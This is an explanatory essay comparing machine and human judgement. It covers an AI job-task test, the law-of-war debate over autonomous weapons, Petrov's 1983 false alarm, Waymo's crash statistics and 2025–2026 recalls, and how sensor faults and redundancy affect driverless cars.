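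A score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the points it earned may be the easy ones, and that they would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. However, employees can usually revise returned work, while the models had only one attempt. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the finding that no model passed any task excludes at least one task that a model could usually do.

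The gap is also closing fast. In February 2026, a senior Epoch researcher tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October. If the October and November rounds are comparable, its successor improved on that by 17 points in about a month.

Mollick (2026) was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked the model for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers, and considered the resulting video about as good as a human expert's, including in its judgement. He also found areas where the model did much worse than people, though he no longer attributes these gaps to simple errors. His request left nearly every choice to the model, whereas Epoch's staff wanted work that fitted their own purposes and house style, which a model can misjudge even if it has good taste.

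### The argument over the use of force

Mistakes about what matters are most serious in war. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a weapon can make the decisions that the laws of war demand. Separately, existing laws and policies already require human judgement.

Two of those decisions are central. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

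Those who think a person must decide whom to attack point out that someone's status in war often depends on what he intends rather than how he looks. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his goats. A soldier who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, describes a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise a game and a parent's fear, while an autonomous weapon in his place might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

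Proportionality is harder still to judge, because there is no common unit for comparing the military value of destroying a bridge with the harm of killing a family. That value also depends on the commander's plan, and may disappear within hours if the enemy retreats another way. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that commanders cannot make the assessment the law requires unless they can foresee what a weapon will strike and under what circumstances. An enemy will also look for ways to fool the software, and any that work will cause the same mistake in every copy of the weapon.

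Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Robots don't feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. They also don't need to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire until a target is clearly identified, even if they are destroyed while waiting. His evidence on how people behave in war includes a US Army survey from Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

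Human judgement also fails without malice. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf during a skirmish with gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. In Kabul in August 2021, American officers watched a man load containers, which probably held water, into his car. They took the containers for explosives and ordered a drone strike that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

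Supporters of autonomy also think a person can judge proportionality in place of the machine. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, has argued that a commander could decide in advance how much civilian harm a given target would justify, and set the weapon to abandon the attack if it detects more. Some targets, such as a warship on an empty sea, raise almost no question of proportionality.

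Each side's argument is strongest in a different setting. A weapon that attacks ships in a remote area may need little judgement, while one that searches a town for fighters needs a great deal. Nobody has published evidence that a machine can tell a farmer with a rifle from a fighter as well as a trained soldier can. Arkin's argument was about robots that might exist one day. Schmitt's solution works only while the commander's assumptions hold, and they can become false during a long flight.

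Researchers could in principle test whether soldiers or machines are better at distinction, because it has right answers. They could show both the same scenes and count their mistakes, as long as the scenes included people trying to deceive them. Proportionality can't be scored this way because it has no agreed answers. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues put hypothetical attacks to military officers and academic experts and found that their views on how much civilian harm was acceptable varied widely. A machine that disagreed with one of these experts might well agree with another. This variation weakens the claim that people weigh lives reliably, but it doesn't show that machines do.

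### Petrov's decision in 1983

People who want a human in charge of such decisions often cite Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre outside Moscow that received warnings from Oko, a new satellite system designed to detect the hot exhaust of American missiles. The system reported one launch, and then four more. Petrov was under orders to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he judged that it was a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

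In later interviews he gave his reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He thought the satellite system was unreliable. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

This was good reasoning, but it does not require a human mind. It can be written as a formula:

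odds of an attack = (chance of an attack that night × chance that an attack would look like this) / chance of a false alarm like this

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack in 1983 was 1%, or about 1 in 36,500 on any one night, that one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, and that the satellites falsely reported a five-missile attack once in three years, or about 1 in 1,100 nights. When such a report came in, the odds that the attack was real would be about 1 to 3,300. A computer could have done this calculation. Oko did not, because its designers had built it to report launches and had not given it an estimate of how the United States would start a war.

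Petrov, like someone who knows that the professor has broken his leg, had relevant knowledge that the system lacked. He knew about American strategy and about the equipment. Engineers could have put both into a program, but they might not have thought to. People can apply their general knowledge to situations that no designer foresaw, which no machine could do in 1983. A present-day language model, trained on a great deal of text about nuclear strategy, might well raise Petrov's objection, but that would not be a good reason to give it his job.

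The calculation also doesn't settle how to respond, which is the harder part of the decision. If half of all real attacks would begin with a few missiles, the odds rise to about 1 to 66. Someone then has to act on a roughly 1.5% chance that nuclear missiles are on their way, when either choice could lead to disaster. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even.

Petrov's decision looks better now than it could have at the time, because we know the alarm was false. In experiments Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly, even though the decision-maker had the same information in both cases. If the missiles had been real, Petrov would be remembered for ignoring a correct warning.

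In hindsight, people may also exaggerate how much depended on him. He had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have seen the same empty radar screens, and Russian officials have since said that a warning from a single source could not have set off an attack. The danger was still real, because the leaders would have had only minutes to decide at a very tense point in the Cold War. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

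The outcome may also have depended on who was on duty. Petrov was an engineer, and he believed that his colleagues, who were soldiers by training, would have reported an attack. Decisions by parole officers and federal judges also vary with who makes them. This inconsistency is a weakness of human judgement, even when the decision is right, as Petrov's was.

One good decision cannot show how often people in such a position decide well. The crew of the *Vincennes* also had to interpret a possible attack within minutes, and they ignored correct information on their own screens. The 1983 incident does support a delay between a warning and any response, so that a second, independent source, such as ground radar, can confirm or contradict the warning.

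### Ability, information and accountability

A person may decide better than a machine because they have more ability or more information. If the machine knew everything the person knows, any remaining gap would come from ability. Epoch's test comes closest to this comparison. The models had about as much background as a new employee and still mistook a faulty set-up for a discovery, so at least part of that gap is in ability. Some of it may still be information, since experienced staff have absorbed years of conversations about what their colleagues and readers want, which would be hard to write down in full for a model.

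In prediction, most of the remaining human advantage seems to come from information the machine lacks. The judges who successfully overruled the bail program presumably saw something in court that was missing from its data. This advantage lasts only until someone records the missing fact in a form the machine can use. That can take a long time, because a fact may matter only once and there may be nowhere to record it. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient has stopped joking with the cleaner, but the patient's chart has no field for that.

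Accountability is different because it is not an ability. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can stand trial, and a doctor who harms a patient may have to explain why and may lose her licence. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody a court could fairly punish. He reasoned that the programmer could not foresee the act, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Critics reply that commanders already answer for weapons whose effects they cannot fully predict, and that the law could hold whoever chose to launch an autonomous weapon responsible for what it does.

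Accountability can improve a decision because the prospect of punishment may make people more careful, but it does not make anyone better at telling a farmer from a fighter. Many people would want a human judge to pass sentence even if a program had proved fairer and more consistent, because they think a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can hear him out and answer for the result. That is a reason to keep a human judge only if the judge really decides, because a judge who signs whatever sentence the program prints is accountable for it but has not given the defendant a human judgement.

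## What driverless cars get right and wrong

Driverless taxis now carry passengers on public roads, so their record is evidence of how well a machine combines detection, perception and judgement. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the best-documented fleet. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

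Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do. But over the past year or so they have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and along freeway lanes closed for roadworks, mistakes most drivers avoid.

### The crash record

American drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, while federal rules make driverless-car companies report even minor ones. Until 2025, those rules counted a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park as a crash. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

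*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, screened the crash reports that Waymo and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of the remaining 736 crashes. A crash that set off an airbag counted, for example, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left did not. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

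Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years would have been involved in about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo began only a limited service there in 2024, so the small sample is weak evidence either way.

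The result depends on how the researchers sorted the crashes. But even if they had wrongly left out one Waymo crash for every one they counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 36% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more than five times the distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over that distance, or about 3 instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. The table shows how the reduction varies by type of crash.

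| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle on its own | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. That may explain why rear-end crashes fell least, since a careful driver can't do much to avoid being hit from behind at a red light.

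Waymo chooses the measures and calculates the results itself, which is a reason for caution. However, it uses crash reports that it must file by law, and it publishes a list of the ones it used so that others can repeat the calculation. The human injury figure is less certain because Waymo raises it to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

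Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjusted rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Even if the San Francisco figure were double the true human rate, Waymo's injury rate there would still be 80% lower than the true human rate.

The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, so they can't be used to compare Waymo with people there. Deaths are too rare to compare. At the national rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, people driving the same distance as Waymo would have had only about three. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo would compare less favorably with sober, attentive drivers, though police records don't make it easy to identify them.

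The insurance institute mainly criticizes the federal data, which it considers too poor for monitoring a much larger fleet. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo volunteers its mileage but its competitors do not, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its competitors' cars. The good results therefore apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general.

### Five recalls in twelve months

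Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means installing new software in them. It recalled earlier versions of the software three times in 2024 and 2025, after cars hit a pickup truck under tow, a telephone pole, and gates and chains. It filed five more recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The table sorts them by what went wrong, with judgement split into prediction and priorities.

| Recall | What the car sensed | What it did | What failed |
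|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | A bus signalling traffic to stop | Slowed or stopped, then moved off too soon | Prediction, then priorities |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed down but drove on | Priorities |
| Freeway roadworks, June 2026 | Not always clear from Waymo's account | Drove past signs or between cones into the works | Perception, priorities or both |
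| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Not clear from Waymo's account | Entered lanes closed to traffic | Perception |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | An officer, until something blocked the view | Did not stay stopped | Keeping track of a signal it could no longer see |

### Why the cars drove past school buses

One of the first cases to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a car that approached the bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA, the federal regulator for car safety, opened an investigation the following month.

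Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that companies file with the regulator. Glare had not hidden the lights, and the software had not mistaken the bus for a broken-down coach. The error developed in four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, as it should.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do. Waymo had changed its method of prediction in a version dated 20 August, and the new method sometimes led the software to conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
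3. An older feature, meant to stop Waymo's cars from holding up buses, then came into play.
4. The car moved off to get out of the way, while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The car first wrongly predicted that the bus was waiting for it to clear the path, when the bus was letting children off. That mistake did harm only because the car's priorities were wrong too. It put the courtesy of keeping out of a bus's way ahead of the legal duty to stop for its red lights. Even if the bus driver had been about to pull away, the car should have stayed where it was until the lights went off.

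The feature that made cars give way existed before August without causing this behaviour. A mistake in how software ranks its aims can therefore stay hidden until engineers change something else. They might test a new prediction method on thousands of recorded journeys, find it more accurate, and still miss the problem, because the danger lies in how another part of the software responds to a few wrong predictions.

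Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction gives staying put for a bus with flashing lights priority over making way for it. This was a sensible repair because it should work even when the prediction is wrong, though it still depends on the car recognising the bus and its signals.

By then, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions connected with the defect. It argued that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it considered its fix sufficient.

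The regulator now doubts that the correction was enough. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also looking into the Austin incidents.

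The correction may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since then is much longer and the fleet has grown. If, to use invented figures, there were 10 incidents in the two months before the correction and 15 in the year after it, most would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters.

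The regulator marked the total number of Waymo's school bus incidents as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March, which would fit a large improvement. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and issues a ticket, and fewer school buses run in the summer, when schools are closed. The incidents after the software fix may also have several causes. In one, a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer about a bus.

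### Water, cones and police officers

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows a clear failure of judgement, because the software detected the danger but responded too weakly.

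Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it on faster roads. The reason may have been that a car that stops there could be hit from behind. If so, the software gave that risk too much weight and the risk of driving into floodwater too little. People also misjudge floodwater, and many of those who drown in American floods have driven into it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) divides the 13 cases in the roadworks recall into two groups. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks on a freeway. Waymo said this happened because the cars did not recognise the signs, which makes it a failure of perception, unless the sensors missed the signs altogether.

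On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. In the second case, the car would be like a driver who sees the cones but swerves into the closed lane to avoid a slow lorry. Waymo's update addressed both possible causes and made cars slow down when they detect that they might be among roadworks.

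The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but from 1 October to 6 November there were eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the risk, but three days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall filing, which attributes the problem to cars misidentifying closed lanes and failing to avoid them. By this account, perception was still at fault five months after an update intended to improve it.

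The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it and clear the road ahead. No sign explains the maneuver. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being puzzled by his first one but staying behind the patrol car because it seemed obvious that an officer weaving with his lights on did not want anyone to pass. In this traffic break, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

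The car may have registered the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle and calculated a safe way round it. If so, it had the position and speed of everything right but did not identify what the officer was doing. Hogan recognized it the first time because he could guess what another person wanted.

The hand-signal recall concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of him. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car could not avoid losing sight of the officer, because none of its sensors can see through an obstacle such as a passing lorry. Its mistake was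 to move off as if his instruction had lapsed, when a human driver would assume that he was still there with his hand up.

Four of the five recalls involved temporary changes to the normal rules of the road. When a driver meets a stop arm, a row of cones or an officer's raised hand, they have to notice the change, work out which rules apply instead and remember them until the normal rules resume. Waymo's cars have had more trouble with these changes than with the permanent rules, which they follow very reliably.

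### Keeping the cars away from trouble

When Waymo does not yet have a fix for a problem, it restricts where or when its cars may drive. Within hours of the flood in April, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Three weeks later, NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy in a letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required Waymo to report a final one.

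Waymo restricted freeway driving in April after the Phoenix cases and again in May after those in the Bay Area. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, although the order applied only to California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had been using freeways. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. At the end of November, keeping the cars off freeways was still the only remedy for the closed-lane recall.

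Unlike a software correction, a restriction doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first. A car that never joins a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault is poor recognition of cones or bad priorities. Further incidents occurred after both the June and 6 November freeway software updates, which were meant to prevent incidents of that kind.

Restrictions work best when the danger stays in a known place. Engineers can remove freeways from a map, but not every street that might flood in a storm. In May, a month after the flood restrictions took effect, Waymo suspended its entire service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes this to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. School buses are harder still to avoid, because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city. Keeping cars away from them would mean suspending the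 service at the start and end of every school day, which is roughly what the Texas authorities had asked for.

Restrictions can also add some risk, because a taxi that avoids the freeway takes longer and passes more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's record on city streets suggests that this risk is small for its cars, but passengers lose that safety advantage if they switch to a human driver because the trip is too slow.

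### How a safer driver can fail at easy things

People usually crash because they are drunk, tired, in a hurry or looking at a phone, not because they don't know how to drive. Software does not have such lapses, which probably accounts for much of the fall in crashes at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's recalls mostly involve cars that were monitoring the road throughout but whose software lacked something an ordinary driver knows, such as what a patrol car is doing when it weaves across the lanes.

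Failures of this second kind hardly affect the average, because the situations that cause them make up a tiny part of all driving:

overall crash rate = (share of ordinary miles × crash rate there) + (share of unusual miles × crash rate there)

Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves something unusual, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The table gives invented crash rates per million miles, chosen so that the overall difference matches the insurance institute's 68%.

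| | Ordinary miles | Unusual miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Driverless cars | 1.25 | 400 | 1.3 |

In this example, driverless cars are 20 times as dangerous as human drivers in unusual situations, yet have 68% fewer crashes overall. If they never crashed in unusual situations, they would still have only 69% fewer. The average is correct, and someone choosing between two taxis should take it seriously, but it is of little use to someone who directs traffic because it barely reflects how the cars handle unusual situations.

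Many of the failures do not enter the average because the cars hit nothing. None of the 11 closed-lane cases in October and November caused a collision, and Waymo reported none among the 13 earlier roadworks cases. But 24 cases are too few to rule out a serious risk. If one such incident in a hundred seriously injured a worker, there would still be a 79% chance of no serious injuries in all 24. Regulators have to act on the risk before the injuries happen, so California could reasonably ban a company's cars from its freeways even though the cars have an excellent crash record.

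A crash does not necessarily mean that the car drove badly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV while parents were dropping off their children. Perhaps no driver could have stopped in time, but a cautious one might have already slowed down after seeing the school, the crossing guard and the other children. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. The average crash rate includes this collision but not the incident in Atlanta in which a driverless car drove past children getting off a bus.

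An average over past miles also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a few weeks before a software update made them drive past stopped school buses, so those miles could not have revealed the fault. Last year's crash rate is a good guide to this year's for human drivers, who change slowly and one at a time. It is less reliable for driverless cars, because one update can change how thousands of them behave.

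Driverless cars' mistakes come in clusters. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right, but seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area roadworks on a single day because they all ran similar software and met similar cones. Corrections also spread quickly. The school-bus update reached the whole fleet in under two weeks.

Rare events also come up much more often for a fleet than for a person. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March and treated about 850,000 miles as a human lifetime of driving. An event that happens once in a million miles would happen to the fleet about four times a week. Many people would never encounter one, but most of those who do cope without practice.

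Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that people illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, and roadworks crashes kill hundreds of people annually. To find out whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at handling school buses or roadworks, researchers would need to know how often the cars succeeded as well as how often they failed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and the confidential count of incidents, the regulator could calculate a failure rate for school buses, which crashes per mile can't provide.

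## Sensors, operating limits and safe stopping

Engineers who know that a car drives badly in fog can add a sensor that works in fog, keep the car off foggy roads, or make it stop when fog forms. None of these needs a person's help during the journey. But to avoid fog or stop for it, the car must detect the fog in time, and fog degrades some of the sensors it would use to do so.

### How each sensor fails

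*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause. The table lists the main faults caused by the surroundings, and adds thermal cameras.

| Sensor | What degrades it | What the data then look like |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low sun, darkness, fog, drops or dirt on the lens | Washed-out or grey areas with no visible objects |
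| Lidar | Fog, heavy rain, snow, dirt on its window, very dark or shiny surfaces, pulses from other lidars | Missing points, or false points in mid-air |
| Radar | Water or dirt on its cover, echoes that bounce off several surfaces | Weak echoes, or "ghost" objects where there is nothing |
| Thermal camera | Surroundings close to body temperature, thick fog, heavy rain | People who blend into the background |

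Radar is the sensor least affected by bad weather, but its resolution is low and wood is almost transparent to it, according to *AD²* (2026). Only an ordinary camera can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one.

Some research assumes radar's advantage instead of measuring it. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tests a combined system on simulated fog and rain that degrade the camera and lidar data but leave the radar data untouched. It justifies this by citing real recordings in which radar stayed stable. That is a reasonable basis for a simulation, but the resulting scores aren't further evidence that radar works in fog.

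Sensors also fail in good weather. A lidar's laser weakens with age, which shortens its range, and vibration or heat can shift a sensor out of alignment. If a camera has turned by one degree, the software will misplace a car 100 metres ahead by about 1.75 metres, half the width of a lane.

### Early and late fusion

Combining data from several sensors is called fusion. In late fusion, separate software for each sensor produces a list of objects, and another program matches the lists. In early fusion, one program receives the data from all the sensors before any software has identified objects. Many systems combine the data at some point in between.

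Early fusion can make better use of weak evidence. Suppose a pedestrian in fog appears as a faint smudge on the camera and a faint echo on the radar. The smudge is three times as likely when someone is there as when nobody is, and the echo is four times as likely. If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, the combined evidence favours a pedestrian by 12 to 1. A late-fusion system that lists an object only when one sensor's evidence reaches 10 to 1 would drop both signals, unless its designers also made it pass on doubtful objects.

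Early fusion needs precise alignment and timing, and a fault in one sensor can corrupt the whole result. Late fusion makes it easier for engineers to see which sensor was wrong. Possenti and colleagues warn that fusion can hide a fault without identifying it, so a car may keep driving normally after losing a sensor, with less protection against the next fault.

Designers must also decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and each falsely report a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes. A car that brakes when either sensor reports someone misses far fewer people, but it brakes unnecessarily about twice as often as it would with one sensor. If it brakes only when both report someone, false alarms become rare, but it misses almost twice as many people as with one sensor. With three sensors and a majority vote, both kinds of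 error fall to about 3 in a million, provided that the sensors' errors are unrelated.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Two channels, each a sensor with the software that reads it, rarely fail independently. If they did, and each missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But mud from a lorry can cover both sensors at once. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* collects definitions of such events, in which one shared cause disables several components at about the same time.

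Safety engineers often use a number called β (beta) for the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then:

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is only 0.0000009. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 20,000 cases. That is 20 times less often than one channel fails alone, but 50 times more often than two independent channels would fail together. Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely helps, because the first term stays the same.

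*Typical Common Cause?*, a blog post about industrial safety equipment, gives 2–5% as the usual assumption for β, but points to a report whose field data produced surprisingly high values. At 20%, both channels would fail about once in 5,000 cases. None of these figures comes from cars, and a camera and a lidar in fog may share many more of their failures than two pressure gauges in a factory.

Weather can make two sensors fail together even when neither affects the other. Suppose 1 journey in 100 is foggy, pedestrians appear equally often on every journey, and each sensor misses a tenth of pedestrians in fog and none in clear air. Each sensor then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors in fog are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100 in fog, which is 1 in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give 1 in a million, which is too low.

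Different kinds of sensor do not help if one model misreads the data from all of them. For example, a camera and a lidar might both clearly register a lorry lying on its side across a motorway, but a network trained only on upright lorries might interpret the shape as part of a bridge. Using a separate network for each sensor would be safer, but the networks would probably still share some mistakes, since the models in Humanity's First Exam tended to fail on the same questions. Another protection is a simple program that brakes for anything solid in the car's path without having to recognise it.

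Other cars in the fleet offer little protection either, because they have the same software and sensors and may make the same mistake, as the seven Waymo cars did at the Bay Area roadworks.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its Full Self-Driving software now relies on cameras alone. Waymo and most other developers of driverless taxis combine cameras with radar and lidar.

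Tesla bases its case for using only cameras on the fact that people drive by sight, on roads whose signs and markings are made for eyes. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which then supply training data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software may not be able to tell which sensor is right when they disagree. Conflicting readings are a real problem. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that bad weather causes them, and that researchers have hardly studied how they affect a car's later decisions.

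Disagreement between sensors is useful because it shows that something is wrong. If radar detects a car ahead and the camera does not, the vehicle should at least slow down. Without radar, it would not get this warning, even if the car ahead is real. Comparing cameras with human eyes also has limits, since drivers can shade their eyes or move their heads, and they still crash in fog.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a federal investigation of Tesla's software, covers nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency also found further crashes in similar conditions, and in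 each, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has since updated the warning system, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also says that direct photon counting removes the effect of glare. Working from the camera's raw light measurements can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from pixels that the sun has saturated or restore what is lost when fog scatters the light.

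In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. It now covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July the agency asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes this as relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on vision, but the document's title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American report, adds that Musk once conceded in private that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, though he said at the time that no good enough radar existed.

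The agency cannot calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among millions of cars without knowing the cars' mileage, which it has asked Tesla to provide. It also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Waymo's low crash rate does not settle the argument either, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their maps, operating limits and support staff. Most of Waymo's recalls concerned faults that another sensor would not have fixed. Tesla's own robotaxi fleet is small, with about 1,000 vehicles in October, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

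Radar is good at detecting a vehicle ahead through fog or dust, so the evidence favours having it in those conditions. Older car radars would have helped less with stationary vehicles, because their software often ignored stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs. No published data show how many crashes modern radar would prevent across all of Tesla's driving.

### Setting operating limits and staying inside them

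Where better sensors are not enough, designers can restrict where and when the car drives. These restrictions must be measurable, because a computer cannot apply a rule as vague as "don't drive in bad weather". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a draft of EU rules, called for manufacturers to state limits such as the minimum visibility in fog, the heaviest rainfall and the deepest water a vehicle could drive through.

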